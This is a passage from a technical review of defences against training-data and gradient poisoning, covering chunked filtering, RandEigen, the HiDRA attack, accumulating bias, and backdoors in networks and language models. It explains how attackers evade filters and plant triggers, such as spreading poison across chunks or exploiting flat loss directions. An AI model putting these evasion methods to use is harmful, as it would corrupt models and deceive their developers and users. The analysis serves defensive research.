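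Per-example gradients for normalisation layers also take little computation, because these layers have few parameters. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* reports that these gradients predict the noise scale in transformers. This relationship holds in ordinary training, but an attacker has no reason to preserve it.

### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small correction BA, where A has r rows and B has r columns. With r = 4 on two matrices in each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, LoRA trains about 2.1 million parameters. Each example's gradient takes 4.2 MB instead of 14 GB, so 5,000 examples need 21 GB. *Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (2026) combines ghost clipping with a different compact adapter, so it never stores per-example gradients.

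If training updates only the adapters, these gradients cover every trainable parameter. The theorem then applies if its other conditions hold, and it requires fewer samples because there are fewer parameters to train. It still guarantees only an approximate critical point.

Using adapter gradients to vet data for full fine-tuning is much riskier. If G is an example's gradient for W, its gradient for B is GAᵀ, which keeps only 4 combinations of the 4,096 input features. Suppose A starts as a random projection and clean gradients vary equally in every direction. A cluster 8.6σ from the clean mean in G is then only about 0.27σ from it in GAᵀ, while the clean variance stays at σ². The variance the cluster adds falls from 3.5σ² to 0.0034σ². The attacker doesn't need to know A for this to happen. Training only the adapters shrinks the poison's effect on the model in the same way, but full fine-tuning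 doesn't shrink it.

### Groups of examples

Filtering the averages of small groups, as with the buckets described earlier, also saves memory. One backward pass gives the average gradient of k examples, so there are k times fewer vectors to store. Grouping reduces the spread from σ to σ/√k but raises the share of contaminated groups to about kε. These effects cancel, so the bound remains of order σ√ε.

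SEVER's proof covers contamination only up to about 3%, so when 1% of examples are poisoned, it allows groups of at most three examples. An ordinary training batch of 128 is far too large, because most such batches contain at least one poisoned example.

Having fewer vectors also worsens the sampling problem. If clean gradients vary equally in all 1.7 million directions, grouping CIFAR-10 examples in tens raises the upper bound on the mean's shift from 0.69σ to about 2σ. The increase is much smaller if the gradients have a low effective rank.

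The defender must also group examples at random, after the attacker has chosen the poison. An attacker who knows the groups in advance can put one poisoned example in each of as many groups as possible. The filter must then either discard a lot of clean data or let poison through.

### Filtering only occasionally

Filtering between training runs fits the theorem best of these shortcuts, because SEVER itself filters on that schedule. Filtering more often may also gain little. When Diakonikolas and colleagues filtered repeatedly and left out the examples already removed, few later steps removed anything. One scoring pass after 100 passes of training adds only a few per cent to the compute. But each round of removal requires another training run, which is acceptable for a small classifier but seems impractical for a large language model.

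A defender with a large model would more likely filter only at a few checkpoints during training. The guarantee on the gradient bias then applies only at those checkpoints, and a poison may take effect between them. If the network learns a backdoor in two passes over the data and the filter runs after every five, the poisoned examples may already have small gradients when the filter first runs. Running the first check early helps with poisons that the network learns quickly, but others may become detectable only later, as the hidden poisons in the Enron tests did.

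### Federated and central training

In federated learning, the participants have already done the expensive part. Each sends the server one vector, and the server never needs a gradient for an individual example. With 100 participants and 1.7 million parameters, the vectors take 680 MB. This goes a long way towards explaining why researchers have tested provable filters on deep networks mostly in federated settings. (Some federated systems use cryptography to show the server only the sum of the vectors, which takes the filter's input away again.)

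In that setting, the theorem's contamination rate is the share of malicious participants, and σ measures how much honest participants' vectors differ from one another. An attacker who adds a few bad examples to every participant's data contaminates every vector, so the theorem guarantees nothing, even if only 1% of all examples are poisoned.

The federated attacker also directly controls its vectors, and the filter compares only 100 vectors in total. With pooled data, the attacker has less control, and the defender has many more gradients to compare but must compute them itself. A filter that fails in a federated test might therefore still work on pooled data, while one that succeeds with 100 vectors might require too much computation there.

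Splitting the pooled data into 100 random shares doesn't let a central trainer filter out poisons with as little computation as federated learning. If 500 of 50,000 images were poisoned, about 99% of the shares would contain at least one poisoned image. Splitting by source works better if the trainer knows where each example came from and the attacker controls only a few of the sources.

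## Finding the direction to filter in millions of dimensions

Once a defender knows the direction in which the gradients vary most, scoring an example takes little more computation than another forward pass, but finding that direction is harder. The textbook method starts from the covariance matrix of the gradients, which for a network with 1.7 million parameters has 2.9 trillion entries and takes up about 12 terabytes. Early implementations for deep networks avoided that matrix by cutting each gradient into short pieces and filtering the pieces separately. This made the filter practical to run, but the provable guarantee no longer applied.

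### Strong and weak aggregators

A robust aggregator takes n vectors, some of them corrupted, and returns an estimate of the clean average. Choudhary and colleagues call an aggregator strong if its worst-case bias does not depend on the number of parameters d, and weak if the bias can grow with √d. The table leaves out constants and logarithms. Its last column applies the formulas to 100 gradients, 20% of them poisoned, from a network with 1.7 million parameters.

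| Aggregator | Worst-case bias | Running time | Steps in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean, geometric median (weak) | σ√(εd) | nd | 2 × 10⁸ |
| Filtering (strong) | σ√ε | εnd³ | 10²⁰ |
| No-Regret (strong) | σ√ε | (n + d³)d | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| Sum of squares (strong) | σ√ε | polynomial in n and d | – |
| Tukey median (strong) | σ√ε | NP-hard in d | – |

No-Regret lowers the weights of suspicious vectors gradually instead of deleting them. The sum-of-squares method solves a large system of polynomial constraints, which current solvers can't handle beyond about ten dimensions. The Tukey median is the point with the most data on both sides of every plane through it, and the known algorithms for finding it take time exponential in the number of dimensions.

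The coordinate-wise median shows where the √d comes from. Suppose 1% of the gradients are poison, and the attacker puts them all on the same side of the clean values in every coordinate. If the clean values are Gaussian, the median of each coordinate moves by only 0.0127 standard deviations. But the errors in different coordinates are at right angles, so their squares add and the total error grows as √d. Over a million coordinates with the same standard deviation σ, the total is about 12.7σ, slightly worse than the 10σ an attacker can achieve against a plain average with a check on gradient length.

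The gap between the bounds for strong and weak aggregators is smaller when the variance is uneven. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) traces the gap to the usual definition of a robust aggregator, which measures spread by the average squared length, a quantity that can grow with the dimension d. Using the largest variance in any one direction instead can improve the bound by a factor of up to √d. The exact ratio between the two bounds is √r, where r is the effective rank. For the last layer of an image classifier, r was measured at 29, which makes a weak aggregator's bound about five times a strong one's.

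### Chunks of 1,000 coordinates

Exact methods for finding the top direction of a d × d matrix take about d³ steps. Choudhary and colleagues estimate 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 dimensions. With cubic scaling, 1.7 million dimensions would take 23 years, and the filter needs a new direction after each round of removals. Practical implementations therefore split every gradient into chunks of 1,000 coordinates, filter each chunk separately, and join the resulting averages. This gives the network 1,700 chunks, each of which takes a fraction of a second.

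Every chunk has its own variance test, so the attacker can shift the average by some amount b in each one. The chunks share no coordinates, so these shifts are also at right angles. With c chunks, the total shift is

√(b² + b² + … + b²) = b√c

and √1,700 is about 41. With 5% poison and a threshold of 4.47σ², the cluster described earlier shifts the average by 0.43σ in a filter that tests whole gradients. If σ² is the limit in every chunk, the same cluster shifts each chunk by 0.43σ and the whole average by almost 18σ.

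An attacker can evade chunk-by-chunk filtering with little planning. If a poisoned gradient lies 355σ from the clean mean in a direction spread evenly over all the coordinates, it is only 8.6σ away in each chunk, so every chunk passes its test. But if 5% of the gradients are poisoned this way, they add about 6,000σ² of variance along that direction in the whole gradient, more than a thousand times the threshold.

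Making the chunks five times larger divides the total shift by only √5, or about 2.2. On a network with roughly 260,000 parameters, increasing the chunk size from 1,000 to 5,000 coordinates raised the time per training step from 35 to 263 seconds.

The factor of 41 assumes the same limit in every chunk. Existing implementations do use a single threshold, based on the chunk with the largest variance. A defender could instead set each chunk's threshold from its own clean variance. The attack would adjust to each threshold, as Choudhary and colleagues reply, but the total shift would then depend on the sum of the chunk variances, which can't exceed rσ². With r = 29, the loss from chunking would be a factor of at most about 5, though the defender would need good estimates of 1,700 thresholds.

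### The HiDRA attack

HiDRA, the attack by Choudhary and colleagues, shifts every chunk by nearly as much as its threshold allows, pulling the average gradient towards zero so that the model stops learning. They prove that the total bias grows in proportion to √(εd), and the bias they measured partway through training matched the predicted value almost exactly.

Their experiments used federated learning with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and identically distributed data. The models were small convolutional networks, with 320,000 parameters for MNIST (digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) and 1.7 million for CIFAR-10. Against chunked filtering, HiDRA lowered accuracy on MNIST from 94% to 7%, below the 10% expected from guessing. It lowered accuracy by 70 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and 62 on CIFAR-10, while earlier attacks lowered it by less than 5 points in the same setting.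 Against No-Regret, accuracy fell by the same amounts on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but the defence was too slow to test on CIFAR-10.

Those figures are for an attacker who knows every honest client's update. HiDRA also worked when the attacker could use only the honest updates of the 20 clients it controlled. Accuracy then fell by 86 points on MNIST, 65 on Fashion-MNIST and 26 on CIFAR-10. The drop may be smaller on CIFAR-10 because its network is larger, since 20 updates give a less reliable estimate of the average's direction when there are more coordinates.

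With fewer malicious clients, the effect depended on the dataset. At 5%, HiDRA reduced accuracy on Fashion-MNIST by 74 points, which again left the model at about chance. At 10%, it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a little over 20 points, and the sharpest drop on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST came between 10% and 20%. The theory predicts a gradual change, because the bias at 5% is about half the bias at 20%. But whether a given bias ruins a model depends on how it compares with the clean average gradient, and that seems to have differed between the datasets.

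The HiDRA paper says that the attack is not stealthy and that a defence designed to detect it could succeed. In the 1,700-chunk case with 20% poison, the paper's formula gives a shift of at least 0.91σ per chunk, or 37σ overall. The poisons then add about 5,600σ² of variance in one direction of the whole gradient. A filter that examined whole gradients would easily detect this if there were enough gradients, or if their effective rank were low enough, to keep sampling noise down.

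HiDRA needs direct control of the gradients, so the experiments don't show that poisoned data could do the same damage. But chunking can help data poisoning even when the attack doesn't target each chunk separately. If the poisons' gradients share a direction that spans many layers, splitting the gradients into chunks makes that direction harder to detect.

### Whether the bottleneck is fundamental

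Choudhary and colleagues argue that the computational bottleneck is fundamental to strong aggregation, because every practical strong aggregator relies on the direction of greatest variance, and exact methods for finding it take d³ steps. But that figure applies to an arbitrary d × d covariance matrix. A covariance matrix computed from n gradients has variance in at most n − 1 directions, so when n is far below d, the full matrix is almost entirely redundant.

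The n × n table of inner products described earlier gives the same scores without it. Filling the table takes about n²d steps, or 1.7 × 10¹⁰ for 100 gradients and 1.7 million parameters, which a modern GPU can do in milliseconds. Finding the table's top eigenvector adds only about a million steps. The defender can compute the table once and reuse it after removing a gradient, since the removal only deletes a row and a column and changes the centring.

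HiDRA acknowledges that approximate methods need only about n²d steps. Its experiments therefore didn't need chunking, and the √d loss came from chunking rather than from filtering itself.

With 50,000 gradients, the table would take about 4 × 10¹⁵ steps to compute, and power iteration needs fewer. It starts from a random direction v, computes each centred gradient's projection onto v, and adds up the gradients weighted by those projections. The sum, rescaled to length 1, is the new v. Each round amplifies the components of v along high-variance directions the most, so v turns towards the direction of highest variance. About a dozen rounds are enough to estimate that variance to within a factor of two, even with 1.7 million parameters.

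Power iteration also works without stored gradients. The weighted sum of gradients is the gradient of a weighted loss, which ordinary backpropagation computes, so each round takes about a third more compute than one pass of training. A dozen rounds take roughly as much compute as sixteen training passes. A defender could do this for a small classifier between training runs, but not at every training step.

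Choudhary and colleagues argue for their claim with a reduction. They construct a set of vectors for which any strong aggregator can be used to find the direction of greatest variance.

1. Most of the vectors are Gaussian, with equal variance in every direction. The corrupted ones lie along two random perpendicular directions, half along each, and are about as long as the others.
2. The direction of greatest variance is close to the difference between the two corrupted directions.
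3. Subtracting the robust average from the plain average gives a vector that points towards the corrupted examples, and their large projections onto it identify them.
4. Any two perpendicular corrupted examples then give the difference in step 2.

Apart from running the aggregator, all this takes only about nd steps, so a fast strong aggregator would give us a fast way to find the top direction, at least for sets of this kind.

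For these sets, however, power iteration quickly finds the direction of largest variance. In the construction, the second-largest variance is about 1 − ε times the largest. With ε = 0.2, each round shrinks the unwanted component by a fifth relative to the wanted one, and fifty rounds reduce it to about one part in 100,000. Each round takes on the order of nd steps, so the reduction is valid but doesn't rule out strong aggregators that run in close to linear time.

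The paper itself mentions two such aggregators. One takes about nd/ε⁶ steps, and when 1% of the data is poisoned, 1/ε⁶ alone is a trillion. It also depends on a solver that its authors could not find for large d. The other takes nearly nd steps but requires the number of corrupted directions in advance. The paper's conclusion also limits the claim to deterministic aggregators that work for all feasible distributions, and suggests randomised ones as future work.

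### How RandEigen finds the direction

RandEigen, an aggregator published in 2025, follows that suggestion. It works on whole gradients, needs no estimate of σ, and has three main parts.

- Random projection. The server multiplies every gradient by the same d × k matrix of random Gaussian numbers, scaled so that lengths stay about the same. With the settings used in the tests, k is 100 times the logarithm of d, or about 1,400 for 1.7 million parameters.
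- Power iteration. The server estimates the top direction of the shortened vectors. It then removes each vector with a probability proportional to its distance from the mean along that direction, so the farthest one always goes.
- A stopping rule. The server repeats the second part until the top eigenvalue changes by no more than one part in 100,000 between rounds. It also stops after 2εn rounds, or once no more than a share 1 − 5ε of the vectors remains.

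At the end, the server averages the surviving gradients at their full length, so the projection affects only which ones it removes.

Projecting n gradients from d dimensions to k takes about ndk steps, while computing the table of their inner products takes n²d. Projecting saves time only when there are more gradients than projected dimensions. With 100 gradients and k = 1,400, it takes about 14 times as many steps as the exact table. RandEigen is fast mostly because it avoids the 1,000 × 1,000 covariance matrices, which the exact method would also avoid.

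The random matrix also takes up nearly 10 GB of memory for a model with 1.7 million parameters, because it has about 2.4 billion entries. For BERT, a language model with about 134 million parameters in these tests, it would take up a terabyte. RandEigen reportedly uses at most 0.05 GB of extra GPU memory, which is possible only if the software generates the matrix in pieces or stores it somewhere else. Generating it in pieces from a random seed avoids the storage problem but takes extra time.

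That seed has to remain secret until the attacker has finalized the poison. The projection maps 1.7 million dimensions to 1,400, so it sends more than 99.9% of them to zero. An attacker who knew the matrix could put the malicious part of a gradient in those dimensions, where the filter would not detect it. The published algorithm prevents this by drawing a new matrix each time the server aggregates, as long as nobody can predict the random numbers.

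### What a random projection preserves

Random projection nearly preserves the distances between vectors. *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (2026) uses this to speed up distance-based aggregators, and concludes from theory and experiments that projecting first introduces no new weakness. That makes sense for a distance-based rule, because projection barely changes the distances it relies on. The rule also keeps its weak, dimension-dependent bound after projection.

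A filter like SEVER instead relies on the variance in single directions, and projection can hide a cluster from it, as happened with the adapter gradients. If clean gradients have standard deviation σ in each of 1.7 million directions, projecting them into 1,400 keeps their typical length but raises their standard deviation in each direction to about 34σ. A cluster of poisons 8.6σ from the mean stays at that distance, which is only a quarter of the new standard deviation.

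With evenly spread variance, projecting therefore weakens the filter almost as much as chunking does, by a factor of about 34 instead of 41. Projecting hardly weakens the filter if the effective rank r is far below k. With r = 29, it adds only about 0.02σ² of variance. Projection also matters less with just 100 gradients, because sampling noise has already raised the clean variance to about 17,000σ² in the evenly spread case.

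### What the tests show

RandEigen's developers tested it in federated learning, with 100 clients for image classification and 20 for fine-tuning BERT to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The table gives their results when 20% of clients were malicious. Without an attack, accuracy under RandEigen was 94.5% on MNIST, 81.1% on Fashion-MNIST and 92.5% for BERT.

| Attack | Measure | No defence | Chunked filtering | RandEigen |
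|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiDRA, MNIST | Accuracy | 10.0% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
| HiDRA, Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy | 8.8% | 10.1% | 76.8% |
| HiDRA, BERT | Accuracy | 44.77% | 43.66% | 92.66% |
| Trimmed-mean attack, MNIST | Accuracy | 14.7% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Targeted attack, MNIST | Attack success | 100% | 30% | 10% |
| Backdoor through word embeddings, BERT | Attack success | 100% | 9.12% | 6.58% |

RandEigen and chunked filtering performed very differently under HiDRA, but about equally well against the older attacks, except the targeted one. This fits the explanation that HiDRA's advantage came from the chunks.

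On MNIST, RandEigen took 2 to 3 seconds per aggregation, while chunked filtering took more than 30. The BERT timings are harder to accept because, even with a fifth as many clients, BERT's gradients contain about a hundred times as many numbers. Yet under HiDRA, chunked filtering took 37.47 seconds on both MNIST and BERT, and RandEigen was slightly faster on BERT than on MNIST.

RandEigen also did well in central training on MNIST, with less than 5% of the data poisoned. It cut the success rate of an attack based on the gradient-matching method of *Witches' Brew* from 87.0% to 4.2%. For a subpopulation attack, which is meant to make the model fail on one kind of input, the rate fell from 93.0% to 3.1%. Accuracy dropped by less than a percentage point in both cases. These are the only tests of RandEigen on poisoned data rather than malicious gradients. In the first training step, the poisoned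 gradients were clear outliers along the top direction, so the attacks hadn't been designed to avoid this kind of filter.

RandEigen's developers also adapted an attack that plants a backdoor by editing a finished model's parameters. In their version, each malicious client sends the edit as an update. RandEigen cut the attack's success rate from about 94% to 2.5% or less. In the federated tests, the defence worked at contamination rates up to about 33%, far above the 8.3% that its proof covers.

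To protect clean data, the filter is meant to stop when a share 1 − 5ε of the vectors remains. This safeguard no longer works at those high rates, because the share is zero at ε = 0.2. The eigenvalue test is also unlikely to stop the filter early, because every round removes at least the most extreme vector, and with only 100 vectors this normally changes the top eigenvalue by far more than one part in 100,000. If the projections of 100 clean vectors are Gaussian, a single round would remove about 30 of them, and the procedure as printed would soon run out of vectors at ε = 0.2. The good results suggest that the tested code stops sooner.

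Discarding clean clients does little harm when they all hold the same kind of data, because an average over 70 of them is nearly as good as one over 100. It could do much more harm if some clients held data that nobody else had.

### The proven constant

RandEigen's developers describe its bias as near-optimal. Their theorem says that the expected bias is at most

√20 · (2/ε + 2) · σ

where σ is the largest standard deviation in the clean sample. At ε = 1/12, the highest contamination rate the theorem covers, this is about 116σ. At 1% poison it is 903σ, and at 0.1% almost 9,000σ. The bound gets worse as the poison gets scarcer, whereas the optimal bias of order σ√ε gets better.

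The 2/ε comes from the proof's definition of an outlier. The stability condition allows a share ε of the clean vectors to lie on the order of σ/ε from the mean, so the proof counts any vector within about √20 · 2σ/ε as an inlier. It then uses that radius as the limit on the average's bias, even though poisons are only a small share of the vectors. When the filter removes every outlier, accounting for that small share lowers the limit to the order of 10σ, which still doesn't shrink as ε does. The paper calls the bias near-optimal in the sense that, for a fixed ε, the printed bound is a constant times σ, with no factor of d.

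For most models, RandEigen's bound is weaker than the bound from a simple length check. With equal variance in all directions, the length check limits the shift to about ε√d·σ. At 1% poison, RandEigen's bound is smaller only for models with more than about 8 billion parameters. At the maximum rate of 1/12, that threshold falls to just under 2 million. This is a weakness of the proof more than of the filter, since RandEigen clearly does more than check lengths in the experiments.

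The analysis of the random projection also has a gap. It shows that, for any one vector, the projection changes the probability of removal by at most 1/9, except with a probability of at most 8/d^0.225. This bound on the failure probability is 48% for the 260,000-parameter networks in the image tests, 32% for 1.7 million parameters, and still 12% for BERT. If the guarantee could fail for a third of the vectors individually, it provides very little assurance about 100 of them together. A larger k would fix this, but the running time would grow in proportion.

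### Attacks designed for the new filter

HiDRA adapts to filters that work in chunks and use a known threshold. RandEigen does neither, and its developers attribute their success partly to HiDRA's reliance on a sharp threshold. An attacker who knew about RandEigen would choose a different strategy. Suppose the attacker places 20% of the gradients only 2σ from the clean mean, all in one direction. Before any removal, they shift the average by 0.4σ, and in the first round each is about twice as likely to be removed as an average clean gradient. It would take an experiment to find out how much of that shift survives later rounds, and as of October 2026 nobody seems to have published one, or a re-analysis of the proof.

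*EnCAgg* (2026) gives some idea of what such a test would involve. It filters gradients by clustering them in a low-dimensional space, and it presents an attack on its own defence. The attacker knows the aggregation rule and the honest clients' gradients, and keeps the malicious gradients similar to the honest ones in the low-dimensional space while disturbing the average in the full space. This would be harder against RandEigen, because the attacker has to choose the malicious gradients before the server draws the projection.

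Secret random numbers don't protect against poisons that resemble clean gradients in every direction. *SpectralKrum* (2025) combines a spectral filter with a rule that picks gradients close to their neighbours, and compares the combination with eight other defences under seven kinds of attack. Spectral methods helped when an attack added variance outside the subspace in which honest updates vary, but gave no advantage when the malicious gradients lay inside it.

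The one later study that seems to have used RandEigen found a similar limit. In *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025) fine-tuned language models with 70 to 410 million parameters on data from 30 simulated clients. Some clients trained on text with a statistical watermark, a hidden pattern in the choice of words, so that they could later prove the model had learned from their data. The server used RandEigen to remove these clients' updates, which stood in for poisoned ones even though the clients were honest.

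RandEigen removed more than 90% of the watermarking clients' updates at every contamination rate from 6.6% to 30%, and the watermark was no longer detectable in the trained model. But about half of the clients it removed were clean, so at the 30% rate it discarded about 16 of the 30 clients in total. The model's loss rose by at most 0.34%, so removing the clean clients did little harm here.

In those runs, the clean clients trained on natural text and the watermarking clients trained on text from a language model, which made the two groups easier to tell apart. When Huang and colleagues gave every client text from a language model, the outcome depended on the strength of the watermark.

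| Strength of watermark | Watermarking clients that survived | Clean share of removals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 60.2% | 92.9% |
| 1 | 21.6% | 80.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 46.2% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 40.7% |

With no watermark, the two groups' data were alike. RandEigen did no better than chance, yet it still discarded over a third of the clients. If 2 of the 30 clients belonged to the watermarking group, as in the lowest-rate runs, random removal would give a clean share of 93.3%. At watermark strength 1, about a fifth of the watermarking clients passed the filter, although too little of the watermark remained for a statistical test to detect it.

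## Why a small gradient error can still let an attack succeed

When σ is modest, examples are plentiful and the defender can filter whole gradients, the theorem by Diakonikolas and colleagues gives an approximate critical point of the clean loss, or a nearly optimal clean loss if the problem is convex. Neither result covers the model's behavior on inputs that contain a trigger.

### When the network fits the poison

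The argument that a backdoored network can satisfy the theorem has four premises.

1. SEVER returns parameters at which the gradient of the average clean loss is small.
2. Clean data contain no triggers, so the average clean loss doesn't depend on the model's output for a triggered input.
3. An overparameterised network can fit the clean and the poisoned examples together.
4. Once the network fits an example, that example's gradient is close to zero.

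A filter that runs after training then has almost no gradient to measure. A classifier with ten classes starts by giving each a probability of about 0.1, so the error p − y has a length of about 0.95. Once the network gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.999, the length is about 0.001. A poison's score depends on the square of its gradient, so it falls by a factor of several hundred thousand unless the derivatives J grow a great deal during training.

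A linear classifier with two features shows the problem. In the clean data, the first feature equals the label, +1 or −1, and the second is always 0. The attacker takes examples from class −1, sets their second feature to 1 as a trigger, and labels them +1. With weights (2, 4), the classifier's prediction for every clean and poisoned example matches its label with a margin of 2. A support vector machine has zero loss and zero gradient at any margin above 1, so SEVER's outlier scores are all zero and its stopping test passes. SEVER then returns a model that puts every triggered input in class +1.

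This loss is convex, and the backdoored weights have the lowest possible clean loss, so they satisfy even SEVER's stronger guarantee for convex problems. Only strong convexity would help, because it forces the weights to be close to the best ones, but the clean loss here is not strongly convex because it does not depend on the second weight.

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) formalises this spare room as the memorisation capacity of a learning problem. This is the largest number of separate sets of inputs for which every combination of labels can be produced by some classifier that still agrees with the true classifier on clean data. A successful backdoor attack of the kind the paper defines exists exactly when the capacity for sets of triggered inputs is above zero. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates the result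 and adds that a capacity of k allows k backdoors at once. In a linear problem with enough unused dimensions, even a random direction works as a trigger, so the attacker needn't know which dimensions the clean data occupy.

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) constructs the backdoor in a neural network directly, by adding a change ΔW to one layer's weights. ΔWx must be 0 for the layer's input x on every clean example, so that the clean outputs stay exactly the same, and must equal whatever value the attacker needs on the attack's inputs. Such a ΔW exists if the layer's input vectors for all the clean and attack examples are linearly independent, which requires the layer to have at least as many inputs as there are examples. A layer with 512 inputs can't meet that condition for 50,000 images, but an attacker may only need to keep the clean outputs approximately unchanged.

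Wang and colleagues also describe two networks that differ only on a tiny region of input space, so gradients on clean data almost never tell them apart. (The printed threshold makes them differ on half of all inputs. Raising it from 1/2 to 3/4 repairs the example, and with 3,072 inputs the region then has a probability below 10⁻¹⁶⁶.)

### Filtering early, stopping early and regularising

A defender can filter before the network has fitted the poison. RandEigen did this in its central MNIST tests, and the attacks mostly failed. But at the start of training every example has about the same error, so a poisoned example stands out only if its features are unusual.

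The filter may also have little time to catch the poison. Suppose 1% of the data is poison whose gradients start 30σ from the clean mean, and the filter's threshold is 4.47σ². The filter catches the poison only while its gradients are more than about 18.7σ from that mean. If this distance shrinks in proportion to the model's remaining error on the poison, the poison passes once the model's probability for the attacker's label has risen from 0.1 to about 0.44.

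Early stopping helps if the network learns the clean patterns before the trigger. That order isn't guaranteed, because a trigger that always comes with the same label may be easier to learn than a difficult clean image. Practitioners also usually decide when to stop by measuring accuracy on clean validation data, which doesn't reveal a backdoor.

Regularisation looks more promising because it removes some of the spare capacity. Suppose the loss in the two-feature example includes a penalty of (ρ/2)|w|², and the trigger sets the second feature to c. The poisons can then hold the second weight at εc/ρ at most, so the backdoor works only if εc² is larger than ρ. At 1% poison, ρ = 0.01 is enough to block a trigger of size 1, but a trigger of size 3 requires ρ = 0.09. A weaker penalty mostly keeps the poisons' gradients from vanishing. With ρ = 0.0001 and c = 1, the fitted poisons' gradients on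 the second weight need an average size of only 0.02, compared with 1 at the start of training, so a filter would still have little to detect.

Manoj and Blum prove a related result for linear classifiers. If the clean classes are separated by a margin and the trigger moves inputs by no more than that margin, a learner with a suitable limit on weight size can't fit a large enough poisoned set perfectly. The remaining training loss is a sign that something is wrong, but it doesn't identify the poisoned examples. If the clean labels are noisy, some loss would remain even without poisoning. The number of poisoned examples the theorem requires also grows as 1/a², where a is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, so a small attack could go undetected.

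They also consider adversarial training, which trains the model to give the same answer no matter which allowed trigger changes an input. A triggered example with the wrong label then conflicts with its clean counterpart, so a large enough attack shows up in the training loss. This avoids the vanishing gradients, but the defender has to know the set of possible triggers.

### Small errors that accumulate

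Filtering at every step avoids waiting until the network has fitted the poison, but it leads to a different problem:

1. The filter limits the bias in each step without reducing it to zero.
2. The attacker can keep the remaining bias pointing in the same direction.
3. Some directions have little or no curvature in the clean loss, so the clean gradient doesn't pull the parameters back.

Suppose the bias along one direction is 0.01 and the step size is 0.1. Each step moves the parameters by 0.001, so 10,000 steps move them by 10. If the clean loss has curvature in that direction, its gradient grows with distance until it cancels the bias. With a curvature of 1, this happens at a distance of 0.01.

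| Curvature of the clean loss | Distance after 10,000 steps | Clean gradient there | Increase in clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.001 | 6.3 | 0.006 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Every row describes an approximate critical point with an error of at most 0.01. The parameters move furthest in the last row, where the movement doesn't change the clean loss.

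Overparameterised networks have many directions in which the training loss is flat to second order. When a network fits all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the curvature of its training loss comes from how its ten outputs per image respond to the parameters, so at most 500,000 directions are curved. A network with 1.7 million parameters therefore has at least 1.2 million flat directions. Moving the parameters along one of them barely changes the outputs on the training images but may change them on other inputs.

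Weight decay adds curvature everywhere, but often too little to matter over a training run. A coefficient of 0.0001 only reduces the drift in the last row from 10 to about 9.5. Shrinking the step size during training reduces the drift more, because the drift is the bias times the sum of the step sizes. If the step size at step t is 0.1/√t, the total drift is about 0.2. But this schedule also slows legitimate learning in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

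The gradients of poisoned data vanish as the model fits the data, but the attack can succeed before that happens. In the two-feature example without a penalty, 1% poison produces a gradient bias of exactly 0.01 on the second weight. With a step size of 0.1, triggered inputs start to change class after about 1,000 steps, while the poisons reach zero loss only after about 2,000. If σ = 1, the poisons never add more than about 0.05σ² of variance, which is far too little to fail the test.

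### Attacks coupled over time, and momentum

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that a broad class of defences in federated learning cannot prevent errors from accumulating. The class covers any rule whose result would not change if the server shuffled the users' identities at every step, including every rule that uses only information from the current step. For each such rule, there is a strongly convex problem on which the final loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least the order of εσ²/ξ, where ξ is the curvature, however long training runs. SEVER's upper bound for strongly convex losses has the same form. (Their σ² is the total variance, which equals the largest variance when the gradients vary along only one direction.) As ξ approaches zero, the error has no upper limit.

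The attack hides a small, steady push inside the random variation of the honest gradients. Karimireddy and colleagues tested it on a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 by 25 workers, five of them malicious. Every robust rule they tried lost significant accuracy when it used no history, although none was a spectral filter.

The proposed defence is worker momentum, which averages each worker's gradients over time and so makes a steady push easier to detect. With momentum tied to the step size, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the average squared clean gradient falls towards zero at a rate of about √(σ²(1/n + ε)/T), for n workers, a malicious fraction ε and T steps. With 20 workers, two of them malicious, and σ = 1, this is about 0.004 after 10,000 steps and 0.0004 after a million, ignoring constants. In the CIFAR-10 tests, a clipping rule combined with momentum performed almost as well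 under the Little is Enough attack as training without an attacker.

This works well against accumulation when the same workers stay malicious throughout. If the set of malicious workers can change at every step, the lower bound applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) simulated three workers and found that momentum led to worse solutions as the malicious role moved between them. A filter applied to random minibatches of pooled data has a similar problem because each batch contains different poisons, though attackers who control only data may not be able to exploit it fully.

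Momentum doesn't address poison that the network has already fitted, because it too guarantees only a small gradient on clean data. Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate problem.

The defence itself can also introduce a steady bias. On a version of MNIST in which each digit was half as common as the one before, models trained with median-based rules learned only the two most common digits and reached 75% accuracy, even though there was no attacker.

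The experiments in *Attack of the Tails* suggest that slow accumulation can also cause a narrow misclassification. The attackers, who made up 0.5–1% of all users in some tests, labelled pictures of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The model learned this misclassification if training ran long enough, even when the attackers took part in few rounds. The effect was weaker when honest users held similar pictures with correct labels. This fits the curvature argument, since those pictures make the clean loss depend on how the model classifies the planes.

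### A few hundred poisoned documents

The filter's error bound shrinks with √ε, so its guarantee looks strongest when very little of the data is poisoned. But a smaller error bound protects the model only if the harm shrinks too. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the harm from some backdoors does not shrink as the poisoned fraction falls.

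The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half as much text and on twice as much. They ran each setup with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each number, for 72 models in all. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

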